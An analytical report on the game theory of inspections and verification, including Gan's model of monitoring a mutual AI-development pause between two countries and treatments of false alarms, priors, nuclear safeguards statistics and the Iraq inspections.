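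Reputation can replace a formal commitment when two parties deal with each other for a long time. *Relational enforcement* models an inspector that carries out inspections even though it already knows what they will find. If it skipped one, the other party would conclude it had stopped paying attention and would stop making an effort. This works best with a fixed timetable, because nobody can tell whether an inspector who visits at random has skipped a visit. But fixed timetables cost more than random visits would under commitment, and they deter only if a violation lasts long enough for the next visit to find it. As violations become shorter-lived, the inspection costs needed for deterrence grow without limit. A hidden data centre would probably still be there at the next visit, but a training run that the state can finish or move between visits is much harder to deter this way.

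An inspector that watches many independent parties can build a reputation while still choosing at random which ones to inspect. It inspects a fixed share of them and publishes the results, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with a public database that listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in a single year. An AI inspector could publish how many data centres it visits in each country, which would show that inspections were continuing. But a single government may control all the sites in its country and can move a secret project to a recently inspected site if it thinks the inspectors are unlikely to return soon.

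Ahmadzadeh proposes a scheme for a regulator that can bind itself to emission standards but not to inspections. The regulator sets standards for a firm whose technology it can learn only through a costly inspection. It announces that if the firm's report calls for an inspection and none takes place, the firm will face an impossibly strict standard. The firm would refuse to operate under that standard, leaving the regulator with nothing, so the regulator carries out the inspection. The scheme supports only inspections that are certain to follow a given report, so the regulator loses the savings from random ones.

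An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a declared data centre to shut down if its scheduled inspection has not taken place. But the regulator in the model inspects because the shutdown would hurt it. A rival government might welcome the closure of the other side's data centre and skip the inspection to bring it about. A missed inspection would therefore have to hurt both countries, for example by suspending permitted training in each, and this still wouldn't affect undeclared sites.

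### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's model combines several of these elements, and each country is both inspector and inspectee. The leading country is six months ahead. During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Gan calls a secret advance a breakout.

In Gan's example, each country gets C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it breaks out and the other never responds, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, but both prefer a mutual pause to a race.

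The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, measured in findings per month. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring up front, and then both choose simultaneously whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one of them advances, monitoring exposes it at random, at an average rate of m per month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window w, the time before the breakout succeeds. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) had studied inspections with a similar deadline, which it called the critical time.

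A breakout escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). The country then gets 3.2, and otherwise it falls back to the race and gets 1.0. Compliance is at least as good when

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

With a window of 12 months, a rate of 0.032 findings per month is enough. At that rate, the average time to a finding is about 31 months, and the chance of a finding within the window is only 32 percent.

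Compared with cooperating, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 from a failed one, so the chance of detection needed to deter it is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent. The same calculation gives 3/(3 + 7), or 30 percent, in the running example. A modest chance of detection deters in both cases because the loss from failure is more than twice the gain from success.

A breakout attempted at this threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that also wants protection against a rival it has misjudged needs more monitoring. It would need about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many, to cut the chance of success to 10 percent over the same window.

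The countries in the example would refuse to pay for that. Monitoring costs each of them 27 times m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This participation limit caps m at 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that level, monitoring would have only about a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout at the start of the pause in time. The agreement can therefore deter a country with the assumed payoffs, but it would offer poor protection against one determined to break out.

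### Whether the other country would restart

Prepayment removes the temptation to stop monitoring, but a finding deters cheating only if the country that receives it would then restart its own programme. Gan requires restarting to be worthwhile at the time, so R must exceed S. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control at stake. Control is worth 4, and the world avoids catastrophe in a race with a probability of 60 percent, so the recovered share is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The country also spends an extra 0.6 on development and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which lowers its expected value from survival by 0.2. These losses total 0.8, which is less than 1.2, so it restarts.

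The result depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. The paper's separate simulation of AI development gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. It takes its main risk target from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout at the start of the pause. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

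The most uncomfortable result in the paper seems to be that greater worry about catastrophe gives governments a stronger reason to want a pause but also makes them less willing to carry out the threat that would protect the pause.

### Why the agreement runs out

The response window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a breakout that starts later moves faster. If the follower broke out at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. That is twice its six-month lag, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

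| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from a race is 1.00. The deterrence requirement reaches the participation limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, and the countries would refuse to pay for it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause.

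Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan chose the values of survival and strategic control, and says that no evidence guides them. Gan also picked the catastrophe probabilities in the game, the development costs, the monitoring cost of 27 and the leader's fixed response window of 12 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Other reasonable choices move the date a long way:

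| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

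The payoffs are also implicitly based on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower breaks out still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use its better models for military or political gain before the leader recovers. Otherwise, the follower has less reason to cheat than the payoffs imply.

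The model also leaves out false findings, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten a country's security. Including that security risk would lower the participation limit and bring the end date forward.

In Gan's game, a race remains an equilibrium even when monitoring meets every condition. A country that expects the other to advance does better by advancing too, since racing yields 1.0 and waiting yields less. Enough monitoring makes compliance possible, but each country still has to believe that the other will comply. In the running example, an inspector who commits to 0.41 can count on compliance because only the state can violate.

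## What an alarm means when the prior depends on the inspections

In the running example so far, an inspection either finds a violation or finds nothing, and it never produces a false alarm. Evidence of secret AI training would usually be weaker. An unexplained power draw, for example, may have an innocent cause, and the inspector has to decide whether to act on it.

### Working back to the prior

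Suppose a free sensor monitors the state all the time. It raises an alarm with probability h = 0.90 if the state is violating and a = 0.05 if the state is complying, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of h/a = 18. Acting on an alarm means accusing the state and imposing the penalty. The inspector considers this worthwhile only if the posterior probability of a violation exceeds t = 0.80.

That threshold comes from the inspector's losses. The inspector loses 50 from a violation if it does nothing and 10 if it acts, so acting against a violator reduces its loss by 40. If it loses 160 by acting against an innocent state, acting and doing nothing have the same expected loss when the probability of a violation is 160/(160 + 40) = 0.80. These numbers suit a drastic response, such as ending the agreement, where acting against an innocent state would do more damage than missing a violation.

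The state still gains g = 3 from an unpunished violation and loses b = 7 from a punished one. A complying state loses f = 2 if the inspector wrongly accuses it. If the inspector acted on every alarm, violating would give the state an average payoff of 3 − 0.9 × 10 = −6 and complying would give it −0.1, so it would comply. Every alarm would then be false and not worth acting on. But if the inspector ignored alarms, the state would violate, so the reasoning is circular, as in the original game.

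In equilibrium, the inspector therefore acts on some alarms and ignores others. It will do that only if the posterior after an alarm is exactly 0.80. In odds, this means

q/(1 − q) × h/a = t/(1 − t)

A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, so the prior odds must be 4/18, and q is about 18 percent. A Bayesian inspector would normally start with a prior and calculate the posterior from it. In equilibrium, the inspector's losses determine the posterior, and we use it to calculate the only prior consistent with it.

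The state's indifference determines how often the inspector acts. If it acts on a share r of alarms, a violator expects g − hr(g + b) and a complier expects −arf. Setting these equal gives

r = g / (h(g + b) − af) = 3 / (9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.34

So the inspector ignores about two alarms in three, even though each has an 80 percent chance of being genuine. A violator faces a 30 percent chance of punishment, and a complier faces a 1.7 percent chance of a wrongful accusation.

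### What a better sensor changes

Suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, which raises the likelihood ratio to 90. If the prior stayed at 18 percent, the posterior after an alarm would rise to 95 percent and the inspector would act on every alarm. A state that knew about the improvement would expect this and violate less often. The equilibrium prior odds fall to 4/90, so q is about 4 percent, and the posterior after an alarm is 80 percent again.

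| Sensor | Violation probability q | Posterior after an alarm | Share of alarms the inspector acts on | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.90, a = 0.05 | 18% | 80% | 34% | 9.1 |
| h = 0.99, a = 0.05 | 17% | 80% | 31% | 8.4 |
| h = 0.90, a = 0.025 | 10% | 80% | 34% | 5.0 |
| h = 0.90, a = 0.01 | 4% | 80% | 33% | 2.1 |

The better sensor helps the inspector a lot, but only by reducing violations. Alarms become rarer, but a given alarm is no more likely to indicate a violation. Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection, because a sensor that already catches 90 percent of violations can improve its likelihood ratio only slightly by catching more.

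All of this assumes that the state knows about the sensor. If the inspector kept the improvement secret, the state would go on violating 18 percent of the time, and an alarm would mean a 95 percent chance of a violation. The inspector would have much better evidence, but its expected loss would be 3.9 instead of 2.1.

The inspector's own stakes, by contrast, change what an alarm means. Suppose the inspector would lose 100 instead of 50 from a hidden violation. Acting on a real violation then leaves it 90 better off, and the break-even point falls to 64 percent. With the original sensor, q falls to 9 percent, and the same alarm now implies a 64 percent probability of a violation.

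The figure is much lower when the response to an alarm is less burdensome. A visit, as in the original game, is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds 1/30. If the inspector answers alarms only with visits, the equilibrium prior is about 0.2 percent, and the probability of a violation after an alarm is 3.3 percent. Inspectors who respond this way should expect nearly all alarms to be false, and this would not be evidence of poor sensors.

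### O'Neill on ambiguous evidence

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that a government with a better verification system can be less sure of guilt after an alarm than it would have been with a worse one. The better system makes suspicious evidence more reliable, but if the other side knows about the improvement, a violation also becomes less likely. If the prior falls far enough, the government will be less sure of guilt after an alarm. O'Neill therefore argues that limiting ambiguous situations was the wrong aim for the Reagan administration. Eugene Rostow, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had said in 1981 that the administration would seek verification provisions that did this.

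O'Neill's model resembles the alarm model above, except that only the state knows how much it would gain from cheating. The inspector considers every gain between 0 and 1 equally likely. The inspector's payoff is 1 for leaving a complying state alone, −1 for leaving a violator alone and 0 for making an accusation, so it should accuse when the probability of a violation is above 50 percent. An indicator returns either "guilty" or "innocent".

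| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "guilty" if the state violates | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of "guilty" if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Equilibrium violation probability | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

With the improved indicator, a "guilty" result leaves the inspector as unsure as it could possibly be. It is still much better off. On O'Neill's stated payoffs, its expected benefit rises from 0 to 0.77. (The paper prints 0.73 and 0.89, figures that result from adding the losses from unaccused violators instead of subtracting them.)

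In O'Neill's example the posterior after an alarm falls when the indicator improves, whereas in the table of sensors it stayed at 80 percent. This is because O'Neill's original indicator is too weak to deter the state by itself. The same happens in the running example if the first sensor is poor enough. If h is only 0.25 and a is still 0.05, a violation pays 3 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 even when the inspector acts on every alarm, so the state violates. In equilibrium the inspector must therefore sometimes accuse the state without an alarm, which it will do only if the posterior after silence is 80 percent. For that, q must be 84 percent, and an alarm then raises the probability of a violation to 96 percent. Replacing this sensor with one that catches 90 percent of violations cuts q to 18 percent and lowers the posterior after an alarm to 80 percent.

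In this version, both sides know that the state gains 3, so O'Neill's result does not depend on the state's private information.

When sensors are weak, a better one can also increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved indicator gives half as many false "guilty" results and catches slightly more violators, yet the violation probability rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. O'Neill explains that the inspector becomes more cautious in order to exploit the indicator's low false-alarm rate, and the state takes advantage. The arithmetic also suggests an explanation based on "innocent" results. Both indicators are weak enough that the inspector sometimes accuses after such a result. The improved indicator makes the result more reassuring, so violations must be more common before the inspector will accuse anyway. Both sides still prefer the improved indicator, mainly because it leads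 to less than half as many accusations of innocent states.

O'Neill assumes that the inspector cannot commit itself to a rule for making accusations. Such a rule would sometimes require it to accuse a state that it believed innocent, and O'Neill was unwilling to assume that it would do so without a political mechanism to force it. If such a mechanism existed, the inspector in the running example could promise to act on slightly more than 34 percent of alarms. The state would then comply, and every alarm would be false. The inspector's expected loss would fall from 9.1 to 2.7, and the remaining loss would come entirely from wrongful accusations.

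The most important assumption is probably that the state can be deterred. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the state is a committed violator. With the original sensor, the equilibrium still holds, because a strategic state violates just often enough to bring the total probability of violation to 18 percent. With the better sensor, the equilibrium requires a total of 4 percent, but the chance of a committed violator keeps it from falling below 10 percent. An alarm then raises the probability of a violation to 91 percent, so the inspector acts on every alarm and a strategic state complies. Better sensors therefore do make alarms more convincing once the remaining suspicion is mostly about states that cannot be deterred. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) reaches a related conclusion about setting the alarm threshold. If a deterrable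 state is likely enough, the inspector should choose the threshold for its deterrent effect, and otherwise it should rely on its prior.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

O'Neill also objects to rating a verification system by its chance of detection alone, because a system that raised an alarm every day would earn the top rating. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described such a scale, on which "high confidence" meant at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation.

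Statisticians who work on nuclear safeguards deal with this by using a method that doesn't need a prior, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s. They treat compliance as the hypothesis to test, set an acceptable false-alarm rate, and choose the test with that rate that is most likely to detect a violation. When the violation has a known form, the best test raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio of the data exceeds a cutoff.

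Suppose a plant's measured shortfall of plutonium averages zero when nothing is missing, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 kilograms. The inspector worries about a diversion of 8 kilograms. If the inspector accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it should raise an alarm for any shortfall above 4.9 kilograms, and it will detect 85 percent of such diversions. If it accepts only a 1 percent rate, the cutoff rises to 7.0 kilograms and the detection rate falls to 63 percent.

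An inspector who uses no prior cannot learn from the test how likely a violation is. A 5 percent false-alarm rate does not make an alarm 95 percent likely to be genuine. For an inspector who starts with a 1 percent prior probability of a violation, an alarm from this test would raise that probability to about 15 percent. O'Neill's survey of verification research describes test-ban studies that inferred guilt from evidence that would have been improbable under compliance. O'Neill notes that this inference is valid only if the same evidence would have been reasonably probable under a violation.

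Rothenstein and Zamir point out the further problem that a violator can influence how the data will look. Suppose the inspector measures the shortfall in four separate periods, with independent errors of the same size, and accepts an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If it tests each period separately, it has a 68 percent chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kilograms in one period, but only a 21 percent chance if the state takes 2 kilograms in each period. Testing the total shortfall gives a 38 percent chance in both cases. Although separate tests are more likely to catch a careless violator who takes everything at once, testing the total is better against one who knows the inspector's method and would spread out the diversion.

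Avenhaus and colleagues justify the safeguards approach by splitting the inspection game in two, as Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) summarize in *Inspection and crime prevention*. In the inner game, the state is violating and the inspector's false-alarm rate is fixed. The state chooses the violation method that is hardest to detect, and the inspector chooses the test that performs best against that method. Because their interests in this game are exactly opposed, the inspector can solve it without estimating how likely a violation is. The outer game then determines the false-alarm rate and the violation probability together.

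The split is possible because the payoffs depend only on whether the state violates and whether an alarm follows. The inspector would care about more than the overall chance of a miss if some methods of violation did more damage than others, or if early detection were worth more than late detection, as it surely would be for AI training.

In the outer game, the announced test that Avenhaus and Okada studied must satisfy h(g + b) − af = g in this report's notation, which is the formula for r with r set to 1. With the running example's payoffs and a single plutonium measurement, the cutoff is 9.6 kilograms. The false-alarm rate is then 0.07 percent, and the detection probability is 30 percent, just high enough to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying.

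The inspector could get the same deterrence from the 5 percent test by ignoring about 64 percent of its alarms at random. But it would then wrongly accuse a complying state 1.8 percent of the time, about 25 times as often as with the higher cutoff, because ignoring alarms at random discards strong evidence that a higher cutoff would keep. Weissenberger makes the same criticism of an earlier model by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, in which the inspector sometimes announces a verdict without looking at its detector. An inspector whose evidence varies in strength should therefore choose a stricter standard of proof and act whenever the evidence meets it.

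A cutoff of 9.6 kilograms, however, fails if the inspector has slightly underestimated the state's gain, as does an announced inspection rate just above the threshold. The conventional 5 percent test, with action on every alarm, would deter a state with a gain of up to 38, but would lead to many more false accusations. So choosing a false-alarm rate involves a judgement about the state's motives, even though the statistics contain no probability of violation.

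Graded evidence also limits O'Neill's result. If the inspector in the plutonium example cannot commit in advance, the equilibrium cutoff is still 9.6 kilograms, and the state diverts material with a probability of about 2.7 percent. The posterior probability of diversion is 80 percent after a shortfall of exactly 9.6 kilograms. It is higher for larger shortfalls and averages 92 percent over all alarms. If a better instrument cuts the standard deviation of the error from 3 kilograms to 2, the average rises to 94 percent, so better measurement makes the evidence a little less ambiguous in this case. O'Neill calls the single yes-or-no indicator unrealistic and uses it to prove only that a better system can be more ambiguous, not that it usually will be.

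### When acting means war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a harsher response to uncertain evidence, preventive war. A state may secretly invest in military power, and its rival may attack first to stop the investment from paying off. Earlier work held that large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth are enough to cause such wars. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts come instead from military investments, which a government chooses to make and can be deterred from making.

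The investment takes time to change the military balance. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva treats this delay as part of the model's key innovation, because it gives the rival a window in which to attack. Gan's model of an AI pause has a similar response window. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before anyone notices. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

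The alarm model shows how often such attacks would hit an innocent state. If acting on an alarm means attacking and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of war with the original sensor is 6.9 percent. One war in five is a mistake, because the posterior probability of cheating after an alarm is 80 percent. The better sensor lowers the chance of war to 1.6 percent, but one war in five is still a mistake. The state would presumably lose more than 2 from a wrongful attack, but raising that loss to 7 barely changes how often the inspector attacks.

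Now suppose the inspector loses 40 from a mistaken attack instead of 160. Its threshold for attacking falls from 80 to 50 percent, which deters more violations. With the original sensor, the violation probability drops from 18 to 5 percent, and the chance of war falls from 6.9 to 3.2 percent. But half of the wars are now mistaken attacks on states that complied, and the chance of such a war rises slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6 percent.

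Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The case fits the model, since the United States attacked on inconclusive evidence and was wrong about the weapons. But one war can't show that the decision followed the model's logic, because a government that had simply overestimated the chance of a weapons programme, or that wanted war for other reasons, could have made the same mistake.

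A government that suspected a rival of running an AI programme might be able to sabotage a data centre instead of invading. If it could do this with little harm to itself, it would have reason to act on weaker evidence, and its rivals would have reason to fear an attack even if they were keeping the agreement.

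## Subjective priors about the act and about the kind of state

The equilibrium calculations so far assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and expects the other to reach the same solution. An inspector that doubts these assumptions can form a belief about what the state will do and choose the best response to that belief. It might hold a prior on the act, such as a 10 percent chance that the state is training a forbidden model this year. Or it might hold a prior on the kind of state it faces and calculate the chance of a violation from that.

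### Betting on an opponent's move

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked what becomes of game theory if a player treats an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), describes their advice as assigning subjective probabilities to the other players' moves, then taking the action with the highest expected utility. Levi adds that rational players who follow this advice need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. According to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions*, DeGroot and Kadane reached the same conclusion in 1983 for games in which players move in sequence.

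In the running example, an inspector who follows this advice needs to know only whether its prior is above 1/30. This is the same number as in the equilibrium, but here it is only a break-even point, not a prediction about the state.

John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach discards the players' knowledge that they are rational and expect each other to be rational. He also thought that equilibrium theory could help players form reasonable expectations when they doubted each other's rationality.

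In an inspection game, however, mutual rationality rules out very little. A rational state might violate because it expects no inspection. It might expect none because it thinks the inspector expects compliance, and the inspector might expect compliance because it thinks the state expects an inspection. Every action in the game can be justified in this way, and game theorists call such actions rationalizable. Deriving the 1/30 figure also requires each side's belief about the other to be correct. *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities* (Liu and Xiong, 2017) calls this requirement extremely stringent and unrealistic.

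Harsanyi's point about reasonable expectations seems stronger. A 10 percent prior is wrong if the state foresees the inspections that follow from it, so an inspector who holds that prior should be able to explain why the state might violate anyway. The state might underestimate how often inspections happen, gain more than 3 from a hidden model, or not respond to incentives at all.

Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation for games*, address the complaint that nobody knows where a prior on an opponent's move comes from. They argue that an analyst can find this prior the same way as any other. One standard method uses bets. If an analyst is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the state violates and one with a 10 percent chance of paying $100, the analyst's prior is 10 percent.

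Bets work less well when the bettor is also a player. An inspector who would win money from a violation has a new reason to let one happen, and a state that knew about the bet would take this into account. Asking analysts who have no say over inspections avoids most of this problem, although the state may still respond to their conclusions.

### Deriving the prior from the state's decision

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a more structured way to find the prior, with applications to counterterrorism and corporate competition. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains, the analyst takes one side and models the opponent's decision. The analyst doesn't know the opponent's payoffs or beliefs, so puts a probability distribution on each. A computer then draws many possible opponents from these distributions and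 works out the best action for each. The share that would attack is the analyst's probability of an attack.

Suppose the inspector thinks that the state's gain from a hidden violation is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 6, and that the state's estimate of the inspection probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

| State's gain | State violates if it expects inspections less often than | Chance that it violates |
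|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 62% | 63% |

The average is about 28 percent, so the inspector should inspect. If the inspector instead thinks the state's estimate is between 50 and 100 percent, the average falls to about 8 percent. The average therefore depends heavily on what the inspector thinks the state believes about the inspector, which may be the hardest part of the calculation to learn.

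Banks and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about an opponent's payoffs and beliefs from "concept uncertainty", their term for uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. A state might look for an equilibrium, or it might assume that the inspector will keep inspecting 20 percent of the time, as it always has. A state that assumes this violates, and an inspector who foresees the violation inspects every time. But a state that foresees the inspector's reasoning complies, so the predicted action flips each time the state thinks one step further ahead. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely go beyond two steps, except in highly structured games such as chess. A government with a staff of analysts might go further.

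They suggest that the analyst stop when information runs out and use a distribution that assumes as little as possible. This choice is less neutral than it sounds. If the state gains 3 and its estimate of the inspection probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the chance of a violation is 40 percent, which is high enough to justify inspecting every time.

If the two sides have dealt with each other before, the analyst can use the record. One simple method starts with imaginary past observations and adds the real ones. Suppose the inspector begins as if it had seen one violation in ten periods, for a prior of 10 percent. After 21 periods in which it is sure that the state complied, its estimate is 1/31, just below the break-even point of 1/30, so it stops inspecting. A state that can do the same calculation will comply for 21 periods and violate in the next, so the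 method should be used only for an opponent who isn't thinking strategically, as Banks and colleagues recommend.

Adversarial risk analysis makes each assumption explicit, so two officials who disagree can find out whether they differ about what the state would gain by cheating or about what it believes. But it replaces one uncertain number with several, and the most important of them may be no easier to defend than the original prior.

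### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. One common formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. In 2010, Ezell and four co-authors defended this approach, writing that conditioning a probability on current knowledge is fundamentally the same for terrorism as for natural or engineered systems.

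Brown and Cox (2011) disagree in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the experts to identify the attack with the best chance of success, the attacker carries out whichever one they ranked first, even if the ranking was random.

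In the inspection game, publishing a prior probability of cheating makes it wrong, because the state complies if the prior is 10 percent and violates if it is 1 percent.

Secrecy doesn't remove the whole difficulty, because the attacker may also know more than the defender. In an example from Brown and Cox, attack plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from B to 100,000 and leave A unprotected, or cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. An expert who expects the attacker to choose the more promising plan would protect only B.

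But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

Past data can mislead for the same reason. In another of their examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B attacks 11 percent, but elite teams carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary teams most of the B attacks. A defender who sees only the success rates would strengthen the defences against A.

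| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 46% succeed | 11% succeed |
| Elite teams | 50% succeed | 91% succeed |
| Ordinary teams | 5% succeed | 10% succeed |

B is easier for both kinds of team. If better defences against A push attackers towards B, each kind of team's success rate roughly doubles.

Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample, however simple, refutes a general claim.

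Brown and Cox's counterexamples are correct, but they support a narrower conclusion than Brown and Cox sometimes suggest. In the example with two plans, the defender does better by replacing a bad probability with a good one. The expert gave plan B a probability of 100 percent, and modelling what the attacker could find out reduces this to 60 percent. Adversarial risk analysis obtains probabilities in much the same way.

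They also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts' probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. If so, that counts against asking experts for a number directly, but a probability worked out from the opponent's incentives could still be useful. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend considering a set of possible probabilities and preparing for the worst of them.

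### Clean inspections in Iraq

A high prior on the act of cheating can also make an inspector slow to accept evidence of compliance. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its forbidden weapons programmes. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States still invaded in March 2003.

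Suppose, for illustration, that a Bayesian starts out 95 percent sure that a state has a programme, and that each inspection would independently find an existing programme with probability 0.75. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, because a violator would produce one a quarter of the time and a complier always would. Five clean inspections bring the probability of a programme below 2 percent.

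Now suppose the inspector thinks that a violator would have an 80 percent chance of hiding its programme where no inspection could find it. Repeated inspections would not find a programme hidden this way, so the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.8, however many inspections come back clean.

| Clean inspections | Prior 95%, independent misses | Prior 95%, probable concealment | Prior 50%, probable concealment |
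|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 23% | 94% | 45% |
| 5 | 2% | 94% | 44% |

The strong prior keeps the probability high, but the belief in concealment stops the evidence from reducing it. An inspector who holds the same belief but starts at 50 percent barely changes their estimate either. Before relying on a strong prior, officials should therefore ask how many clean inspections would change their minds. If no number would, the inspections can still deter or delay a violation, but they can't show whether there is one.

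A clean inspection can't by itself make a violation more likely, as long as violators are at least as likely as compliers to be caught with something. It does raise the probability that a violation, if there is one, is well concealed. In the example, that probability rises from 80 percent to more than 99 percent after three clean inspections. Observers could easily mistake growing confidence that any weapons are well hidden for growing confidence that there are weapons.

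A similar problem could arise with secret AI training. Clean visits to declared data centres would provide little evidence against a project that the inspector believes is at an undeclared one. Visits to sites that intelligence agencies had identified would be more informative, because a series of empty sites would also cast doubt on the sources behind the prior.

### A prior on the kind of state

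Subjective belief and equilibrium analysis can be combined by using a prior for the kind of state the inspector faces and the equilibrium for what a strategic state does. Let m be the probability that the state is a committed violator and n the probability that it is an unconditional complier. With the remaining probability, 1 − m − n, the state is strategic and has the payoffs in the running example. The results that follow are this report's own calculations.

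The total violation probability q lies between m and 1 − n. The choices of strategic states determine where in this range it falls, and the outcome depends on how the two limits compare with the equilibrium value q* = 1/30.

If m is below q* and 1 − n is above it, strategic states violate just often enough to bring the total to q*, for the same reason as in the original game. If x is the probability that a strategic state violates, then

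m + (1 − m − n)x = q*, so x = (q* − m)/(1 − m − n)

If m is above q*, inspections are worthwhile even when every strategic state complies. The inspector therefore always inspects, strategic states comply, and the total probability of violation is m. If 1 − n is below q*, inspections aren't worthwhile even when every strategic state violates. The inspector never inspects, so every strategic state violates and the total is 1 − n. In every case, the equilibrium violation probability is the middle value of m, q* and 1 − n.

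| Committed violators m | Unconditional compliers n | Strategic state violates | Total violation probability q | Inspection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 40% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Suppose new intelligence raises the probability of a committed violator from 1 to 3 percent. Strategic states violate less often, which exactly offsets the increase, so the total probability of a violation doesn't change. But the chance that a committed violator is behind any violation that does occur rises from 30 to 90 percent, so the threat of a penalty is much less likely to prevent another.

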